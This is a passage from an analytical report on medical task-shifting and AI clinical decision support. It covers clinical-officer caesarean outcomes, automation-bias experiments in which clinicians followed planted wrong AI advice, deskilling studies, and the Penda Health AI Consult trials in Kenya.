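Surgery is a harder test because a written protocol can't supply surgical skill, and a woman in obstructed labour may not survive a long journey to a surgeon. Wilson and colleagues combined six studies, covering 16,018 women, that compared caesareans by clinical officers with those by doctors. An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with clinical officers.

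| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the mother | 1.46 | 0.78 to 2.75 |
| Death of the baby around birth | 1.31 | 0.87 to 1.95 |
| Wound infection | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.47 |
| Wound reopening | 1.89 | 1.21 to 2.95 |

Wound complications were more common after operations by clinical officers. The review found no statistically significant difference in deaths, but this is weaker evidence than the non-inferiority result for HIV nurses. The confidence interval for mothers' deaths ranges from a small benefit to almost three times the odds of death, so the six studies together could not rule out a serious danger.

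The worst results came from Burkina Faso, where 3.5% of the clinical officers' patients died, compared with 1.2% of the doctors'. Among the babies, 20% died with clinical officers and 11% with doctors. Some of the gap may come from where they worked. *A cost-effectiveness study of caesarean-section deliveries*, the original Burkina Faso study, shows that obstetricians did 53% of their operations in national hospitals, while clinical officers did none there. In the largest study, from Malawi, the odds of a mother dying were twice as high with clinical officers as with doctors. Adjusting for differences such as rural hospitals and earlier complications reduced this to 1.4 times, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

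None of the six studies assigned patients at random, and the resulting bias can favour either doctors or non-doctors. In Mozambique, doctors did all the planned caesareans, which are safer than emergency ones. In Sierra Leone, the clinical officers had slightly easier cases. *Assessing the impact of anaesthetic and surgical task-shifting globally* reports that 81% of their caesareans were emergencies, compared with 89% of the doctors'.

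Gaps in training probably explain part of what went wrong. In the Malawi study, 2.4% of mothers died when the clinical officer giving the anaesthetic had no formal training in anaesthesia, compared with 0.9% when the officer had that training. Horizontal incisions reopen less often than vertical ones, but surgeons in Mozambique made 97% of their incisions vertically, which a course could correct.

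### How much training and supervision add

AlignMNH's *Effectiveness of strategies to improve health care provider practices* summarises a review by Rowe, Rowe and colleagues (2018) of studies on improving health workers' practice in low- and middle-income countries. Training alone or supervision alone typically raised performance by 10 to 16 percentage points, and the two together by 18 to 19. If community health workers manage 33% of cases correctly, a typical programme with both would raise that to only about 51%.

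A single programme could do far better or worse than that. The measured effects of training ranged from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 61, and Rowe and colleagues rate most of the evidence as low quality. Combining training with supervision gains less than the 20 to 32 points expected from adding their separate gains of 10 to 16 points each, perhaps because both correct the same mistakes.

### Which safeguards carry over to AI

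A regulator can restrict an AI system's tasks much as the Free State restricted its nurses' tasks. The system might at first only renew prescriptions for stable patients, and take on harder tasks only after a period without serious errors. Utah uses a similar staged review for AI prescription renewals. The restriction has to work in practice, because a general-purpose chatbot will discuss almost any illness unless its developer prevents it, whereas a nurse generally knows when a request falls outside her permitted tasks.

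Referral carries over to AI only partly. Some referrals follow a rule, such as IMCI's danger signs, and ordinary software can apply such a rule to a completed form. But if the nurse doesn't notice that a child is unusually sleepy, the form will contain nothing to trigger the rule. Other referrals come from doubt. The STRETCH nurses referred many patients they were allowed to treat, which slowed treatment but gave a doctor the chance to catch mistakes. An AI model, however, may sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

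Researchers can measure how well a model chooses which cases to refer. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases, gets 50 wrong and refers 100 to a doctor, who corrects any errors among them. If the model chose those 100 at random, they would include about five of its errors, and the other 45 would reach patients. If they included 40 of its errors, only ten would reach patients, for the same amount of work by the doctor. A developer who reports only that a model refers 10% of its cases therefore leaves out the important figure, which is the share of its errors that it refers.

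Audit may work better for AI than for people, because cases from clinics that use the same model can be pooled. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that happens once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer must read about 3,000 cases. One clinic with 30 patients a day takes 100 working days to produce that many, but 100 such clinics produce them in one day. Nurses' cases cannot be pooled in this way, because one nurse's cases reveal little about another's mistakes. Reading 3,000 cases still takes 250 hours at five minutes each, and some of the reading must be repeated when the developer changes the model. Clinics also differ in their languages and diseases, so a sample from the capital may miss errors that occur only in a malaria district.

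### Errors that repeat in every clinic

The same uniformity makes an undetected error worse. Suppose 1,000 clinics each see ten children a year with an unusual illness, and each clinic's nurse has a 10% chance of having learned the wrong treatment. About 1,000 children a year, at about 100 clinics, will receive the wrong treatment. If all the clinics instead follow one AI model that has a 10% chance of the same flaw, the expected number of children is still 1,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

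In general, if each of *n* clinics has a probability *p* of making the error, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two clinics, the share of clinics that make it has a variance of

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*

In this example, the standard deviation around the average of 10% is about one percentage point with independent nurses (*ρ* = 0) and 30 points with a single model (*ρ* = 1). A correlation of only 0.1, which might arise if the nurses usually follow the model, gives a standard deviation of about 9.5 points.

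The errors of nurses who follow the same protocol are not fully independent either, because a wrong dose on the IMCI chart would reach every clinic. But a committee of paediatricians can read the whole chart before anyone uses it, whereas nobody can read every answer a language model might give. Shared errors are also harder to notice afterwards. If one nurse keeps making a mistake, the district hospital may see that her patients arrive sicker than those from neighbouring clinics, but if all the clinics make the same mistake, the hospital has no healthier group to compare them with.

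### Why an AI system can't hold a licence as a nurse does

A licence shows that a person has passed certain tests, and it is useful because her abilities change slowly. A developer, however, can replace a model overnight and keep its name. Exams are also less reliable for models than for people, because a model may answer difficult questions well and then fail at something that any nurse who passed would find easy.

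The threat of losing a licence gives a nurse a reason to be careful and to refer when she is unsure. That threat doesn't work on a model, so any such pressure has to fall on the company that makes it or the clinic that uses it. A regulator could authorise one version for a fixed list of tasks and withdraw permission if it did badly, which would resemble a licence in some ways. But suspending a model would leave every clinic that uses it without its help on the same day, whereas striking off a nurse affects only the clinic where she works. The regulator may therefore hesitate to suspend a model, and more so as clinics come to depend on it. Clinics would cope better with a suspension if they were required to keep their paper protocols and practise using them.

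### Doing a task and checking a machine that does it

The trials of nurses, lay counsellors and clinical officers all measured how well people with shorter training did a task, not how well they could check somebody else's answer. A worker may be good at doing a task but poor at checking.

In task-shifting, health workers refer difficult cases to someone who knows more. But when an AI advises them, they often make the final decision despite having less medical knowledge than the AI can supply, as clinical officers did in Kenyan clinics that gave them an AI adviser.

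A protocol can help a nurse check some of an AI system's advice. If the system recommends no antibiotic for a coughing ten-month-old who takes 55 breaths a minute, she can see from the IMCI chart that the advice is wrong. But she could have found the right treatment from the chart alone, so in such cases the system helps mainly by reminding her of steps she might skip. It could help her most with illnesses that are not on the chart, but then she has nothing to check its advice against. A longer protocol would let her check more of the advice, but she would also need the advice less.

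A call centre in Ethiopia avoids part of this problem by putting a more qualified person between the community health worker and the AI. Workers with difficult cases call HEP Assist, run by Last Mile Health and the health ministry, and speak to a clinical supervisor, who consults an AI tool trained on the ministry's protocols. By March 2026, more than 650 workers had used the call centre, in over 6,700 consultations. Last Mile Health reports that the centre resolved 90% of them, meaning that the worker got the guidance she had asked for. This figure does not measure whether the guidance was right or what happened to the patient.

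The partners now plan to give the tool directly to at least 1,800 community health workers, without a call agent in between. The worker who needed help with a case would then also be the one checking the AI's answer. Last Mile Health cites a Community Health Impact Coalition survey of more than 200 community health workers in 12 countries, in which 80% already used AI tools in their daily work. Half had received no training in them or only a very brief session, and one in six did not feel confident about when to question or override the AI. The others may be overconfident, since few of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment noticed that their AI system was failing.

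## Experiments in which people check wrong AI advice

Researchers need to know which AI advice is wrong to measure how well people check it, so they usually plant the errors themselves. They take cases with an established answer, attach advice that is right for most cases and wrong for some, and ask each participant for a final answer.

Researchers may then compare people's accuracy on cases with right and wrong advice, on the same cases with and without advice, or between two randomly chosen groups, only one of which receives the wrong advice. Only a comparison with unaided work can show whether wrong advice leaves people less accurate than no advice.

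Experiments on wrong AI advice take much less time when researchers add cases that the AI gets wrong. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) had pharmacists use an AI model to check photographs of filled medicine bottles. The model was right 98.46% of the time, so a pharmacist who checked 100 bottles would have seen only one or two of its errors. The researchers therefore included extra cases that the model got wrong, lowering its accuracy in the experiment to 79%.

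People can make an error of commission, when they act on wrong advice from an AI, or an error of omission, when they miss something because the AI did not flag it.

### Wrong suggestions about mammograms and eardrums

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

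When the AI's suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference: inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, they rated 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correctly, respectively. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, which in a clinic could lead to unnecessary tests.

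Diagnostic Imaging points out that nobody in this experiment read the mammograms without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to rate, in which case the radiologists would have got some of them wrong even without AI.

In a Swedish experiment, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 medical students and primary care physicians 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each (*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*). The participants had to decide whether each ear was normal, was acutely infected, or had fluid behind the eardrum without an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI system. One of the researchers had made these up, giving the highest probability to the right diagnosis for 18 images and to a wrong one for three.

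Accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 images but fell from 41% to 25% on the other three, for which the advice was wrong. Participants first diagnosed those three correctly in 322 of 777 readings, then gave up the right answer in 174 of the 322 after seeing the advice.

Wrong suggestions appear to have misled even the most experienced physicians, although Hedman and colleagues write that they did not. Among physicians with at least 11 years' experience, accuracy on the three images fell from 56% to 36%. Among medical students, it fell by about as many points, from 35% to 17%. The experienced physicians were still more accurate than the students, mainly because their accuracy was higher to begin with. The study included only 34 experienced physicians, so it cannot establish which group was harder to mislead.

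Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine people read brain scans for aneurysms (weak, bulging arteries). The inexperienced readers rated scans without an aneurysm as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had falsely marked one. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the false mark. Experience therefore seems to reduce the harm from wrong advice by an amount that varies with the task, but even the most experienced readers in the two larger experiments often followed it.

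### Whether the readers improved on the AI

These results can go straight into the formula for an overseer's net effect. Solving it for the AI's error rate, *e*, gives the rate above which her review is worth having:

*e* > *f*/(*c* + *f*)

| Readers | Errors corrected (*c*) | Right advice spoiled (*f*) | Review reduces errors if the AI is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% of the time |
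| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |
| Eardrums, medical students | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Eardrums, up to 5 years' experience | 24% | 19% | 44% |
| Eardrums, 6 to 10 years | 27% | 17% | 39% |
| Eardrums, 11 years or more | 36% | 13% | 27% |

The supposed AI was wrong about 30% of the mammograms in the main set. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, with an error rate of 29%. The inexperienced radiologists were wrong 38% of the time. In the eardrum study, the AI was wrong 14% of the time, and every group did worse than if it had accepted all the advice.

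The least experienced readers corrected wrong advice about as often as they replaced right advice with a wrong answer. People who could not tell right advice from wrong would produce a similar result. The comparison slightly understates the readers' ability, because with several categories to choose from, a reader may correctly reject the AI's answer and then pick another wrong one.

Every group still did better with the eardrum advice than alone. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, although seeing the images a second time may have contributed. A clinic with inexperienced staff could therefore gain a lot from an AI of this quality, even if its staff were no use as overseers. The clinic would make even fewer errors if they accepted every answer, but it would first need to know that the AI was right 86% of the time, and its staff could not establish that.

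### Cancers the AI did not flag

Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham tested errors of omission with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, published in July 2026, ten readers examined 60 cases without the tool and again with it six weeks later. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

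When the tool missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter pauses on these images than when the readers worked alone.

False alarms did not reduce the readers' accuracy in this way. The readers correctly cleared 39% of those cases with the tool, compared with 21% without it. For one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they saw no marks, but only two did when the tool showed three marks with low suspicion scores. The low scores may have reassured them.

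A reader can check a false alarm by looking at the spot the AI marked, but she can find a cancer the AI missed only by searching the whole image as carefully as she would without AI. If she does that every time, the tool saves her little work.

A developer can reduce omissions by making the tool flag more. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a review covering 447,676 screening examinations, compared different thresholds for flagging a mammogram. Moving from a high threshold to a low one cut the proportion of false negatives from 0.12% to 0.02% but raised false positives from 11% to 72%. Chen's team recommends that developers focus on avoiding missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms. They also recommend against increasing the number of marks, because readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.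 A developer would probably need a more accurate model to follow both recommendations.

### Physicians who had learned to question a chatbot

Advice from a language model is harder to check than a mark on an image, because it can be a whole diagnosis with reasons. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in AI would catch a language model's errors (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

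Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

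Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group given errors.

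These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, physicians given flawed advice got the leading diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases where the advice was flawed. If *c* is 62% and *f* is 9.5%, their review would reduce errors whenever the AI was wrong more than about 13% of the time. These physicians did much better than any group of readers in the table, perhaps because they had over 12 minutes per case and could consult other sources. Some of them never looked at the advice, so the trial did not measure only checking.

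The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show that training does not work, although the result is sometimes taken to mean that. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial shows 20 hours of training did not prevent the harm, but not whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, which would also affect a nurse who phones a doctor.

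### When a person and an AI do worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by about 0.23.

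When people outperformed the AI, people and AI together beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone.

An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, included in the analysis, illustrates both outcomes with the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
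| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the birds, the error rate fell from 27% to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. With the hotel reviews, it rose from 27% to 31%, so people must have changed at least 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, even if they corrected none of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the results for radiologists and physicians of differing experience.

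This finding is awkward for places without a qualified overseer, because the AI is most likely to be better than the person checking it there. The comparison with people working alone is more encouraging. Where the AI was better, adding it improved people's performance by 0.74, more than the overall average.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain from combining people with AI when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an October 2026 update of their meta-analysis, includes generative AI and again found a loss. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, the human-AI combination fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps the one from the original meta-analysis, so the loss has not clearly grown.

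Medical studies have had similar results. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 of them and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together rarely achieve everything their combined strengths would allow. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

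These averages cover very different experiments, and some combinations did much better than others. In nearly all the experiments, the person made the final decision on every case. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance, giving some parts to the AI and others to the person. These three averaged a gain of 0.22, but with so few results, the gain could easily be due to chance.

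### Planted errors and real ones

The planted error rates in these studies are far higher than those of a good deployed system. The advice was wrong for 14% of the eardrums, 30% of the main set of mammograms and half of the written cases given to the error group in the Pakistan study. In the Nottingham study, 28 of the 60 cases contained an AI error.

Rarer errors would probably make people check less, so *c* would fall. But people who trust a system also overturn less of its good advice, so *f* would fall too, and the experiments do not show which would fall faster. If a model is right 98.46% of the time, a pharmacist who corrected 25% of its errors would do more good than harm only if they overturned fewer than four in every 1,000 of its right answers.

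The experimental setting also affects whether physicians catch errors. A physician with a written case has fewer chances to find an error because she can't examine the patient, order another test or wait a day to see what happens. Also, nobody is harmed if she is careless.

Results from real patients are more reassuring about using AI. Sánchez describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading, and reduced the reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common. So a programme can do better overall with AI even if particular errors badly mislead radiologists, provided that those errors are rare. The trial did not measure how much the radiologists'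 check contributed, because it had no group in which the AI read alone. It also took place in a country with plenty of expert readers.

None of the main experiments tested nurses or clinical officers. The most similar participants were the Swedish medical students. A clinical officer who has never learned about a disease would probably not check advice on it any better than the students did.

### Whether using AI erodes the ability to check it

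An overseer also needs to keep whatever skill she has. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied deskilling, the loss of a person's own ability after relying on a machine, among 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. The centres introduced software that points out growths in the bowel on live video, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 (summarised in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

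The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, did not change.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so something else may have caused the drop. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The doctors may also have been busier, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out.

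A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used such software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first, adjusted for differences between doctors but not between patients, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A loss as large as the Polish estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69, is therefore unlikely for polyps of this size, but the study could have missed a loss confined to smaller polyps.

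Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell back to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between the doctors, the researchers found that the last phase was not significantly better than the first, so the doctors did not measurably learn from the tool. Trainees normally improve with practice, which could hide a small loss of skill. Some of the doctors also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

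Where people had little skill to start with, the concern is that they may not learn while using AI, rather than that they may lose skill. If an AI identifies a disease that a clinical officer never learned about, she may be no better able to recognise it next time. The results from the Norwegian trainees are weak evidence that this can happen.

### What training and interface design change

Experience helps people catch wrong AI advice, but it takes years to gain. There is little evidence on quicker remedies, including some of the most popular proposals.

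According to the RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammogram study, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, explaining how the system reached it and making users feel accountable for their decisions. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. The Swedish participants saw probabilities with every diagnosis and still followed the wrong diagnoses. Tsai and colleagues found that pharmacists who saw the model's uncertainty spent longer looking at the original images, but this does not by itself mean that they caught more errors.

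Researchers have also varied when people see the AI's advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. But Liu and colleagues found that clinicians benefited more when they reviewed the case and the AI's output together. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, recording a judgement first did not help. These findings may be compatible, because deferring to an AI is harmful only when the AI is wrong.

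A remedy that makes people more sceptical of all advice can therefore help in an experiment with many planted errors but do harm in a clinic where little of the advice is wrong. Suppose a warning leads physicians to correct 35% of wrong advice instead of 25%, but also to change right advice to a wrong answer 8% of the time instead of 5%. If half the advice is wrong, as in the Pakistani error group, the final error rate falls from 40% to 36.5%. If only 5% is wrong, it rises from 8.5% to about 11%.

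A signal that singles out the doubtful cases could avoid this. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In their trial, 72 physicians trained in AI reviewed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

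The physicians in this trial had help checking the advice, because three other models had already examined it. This could suit a clinic with no expert, since the models cost little to run and do not need to be on site. But it works only if the models can spot the errors, and the researchers had inserted the errors in this trial deliberately. Models trained on similar text may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, and the light would then be green when the advice was wrong. A trial using only ChatGPT's own errors would show how often that happens.

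## An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics staffed by clinical officers

Penda Health is a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see most patients. Since February 2024, these officers have been able to use AI Consult, an adviser that runs on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Their use of it provides evidence on how people handle an AI's errors in ordinary care.

### How AI Consult works

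In the first version, an officer who wanted advice clicked a button in the patient's electronic record. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Some officers used the tool only for cases they found difficult, so they would not have consulted it when they were confident but wrong. Officers complained of slow connections and of advice to use drugs that Kenyan pharmacies do not stock.

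Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to check every visit automatically. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that Penda introduced in January 2025:

1. The officer types the patient's complaint, her clinical notes, the tests she orders, her diagnosis and the drugs she prescribes into separate fields.
2. Each time she leaves one of these fields, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o. It adds a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of what deserves an alert. The reply takes under three seconds on average.
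3. A green tick means that the model found no problem. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red pop-up means a possible danger to the patient, and she must acknowledge it before she can continue.
4. She changes her plan or leaves it as it is. If she changes it, the model checks the new version.

Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

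OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who had diagnosed only tonsillitis. AI Consult flagged anaemia in the patient's blood test, and the officer added it to the diagnosis. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

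The model checks the officer's work, and the officer then judges the model's criticism. The model receives only what she types, so it could flag the boy's heart rate but had no information about his heart sounds. The officer can examine the patient, but she may not know enough to tell whether the model's advice is right.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, who worked for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, compared 39,849 visits in a study that OpenAI paid for. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After a month of getting used to the tool, officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without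 it.

One diagnostic error was avoided for every 18.1 visits with the tool, and one treatment error for every 13.9. These figures imply that officers without the tool made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits and treatment errors in about 57%. With the tool, officers made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits, and raters still found a clinically meaningful error in about 49% of treatment plans.

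Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would produce. Random disagreement would not favour either group, but a difference in the length of their notes might. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult typically wrote 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. If an officer asked the right question but didn't write down the answer, a rater could have counted that as an error. Fuller notes, rather than better care, may therefore explain some of the measured improvement.

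Officers often left red alerts unresolved. AI Consult also ran silently for officers in the comparison group, recording the alerts it would have shown them. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert outstanding, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then coached officers and told each of them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed near 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards, but the confidence intervals overlap. Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

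Penda's staff reported two patient deaths for review during the study. One patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced red alerts recommending oxygen, but it is unclear whether the officer saw them, because the tool did not yet display alerts reliably. The other patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, seen by an officer in the group that could not see the alerts.

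### A randomised trial with patients' outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI Consult improved patients' health, run at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases met this definition, without knowing which group the officer was in.

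Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Before adjustment, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Michigan Public reports the 23% decrease, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, so their readers could form opposite impressions.

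The figures can disagree because the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, and by chance officers with AI saw a larger share of the patients at some clinics than at others. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at the clinics where most patients saw an officer with AI, the AI group can have a higher failure rate overall even if AI reduces failures at every clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how.

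| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

AI does better within clinics but worse when all clinics are combined, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares patients at the same clinic, and the researchers used it for their main analysis. They report that the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

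The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore did not establish that AI Consult helps patients, though a large increase in failures is unlikely. It was too small to provide much evidence about rare harms. Fourteen patients in the group with AI and 17 in the group without it died or went into hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these cases to the tool.

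Family physicians again preferred the notes of officers with AI, rating both diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often. However, the researchers found no improvement in specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients received the right antibiotic treatment or whether officers diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these decisions came up in few patients. The model cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents that the AI group saved on antibiotics.

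### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 91.8% of the advice as safe and appropriate and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of their decisions unjustified.

| What the officer did | Safe advice | Neutral advice | Unsafe advice | All alerts | Decisions the panel considered justified |
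|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 180 | 6 | 9 | 195 | 180 |
| Followed it partly | 532 | 25 | 16 | 573 | 86 |
| Did not follow it | 206 | 9 | 17 | 232 | 18 |
| Total | 918 | 40 | 42 | 1,000 | 284 |

Officers had some ability to tell safe advice from unsafe, since they rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice. But unsafe advice was so rare that they rejected 206 safe recommendations and only 17 unsafe ones. Under the formula for an overseer's net effect, someone who catches 40% of errors when 4.2% of outputs are wrong does more good than harm only if they overturn less than 2% of the correct outputs.

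The formula assumes that rejecting good advice always produces an error, which could be unfair to officers whose own plans were also acceptable. The panel evidently thought there were few such cases, because it considered only 18 of the 232 outright rejections justified.

The 71.6% figure probably still overstates how often officers were wrong. It includes 487 cases in which they followed part of the advice, and in some of these they may have followed the most important part. The panel also worked from records, so it may not have known when a patient refused a test or could not pay for it. But if every case of partial compliance is left out, 214 alerts remain that the panel thought officers had dismissed without good reason.

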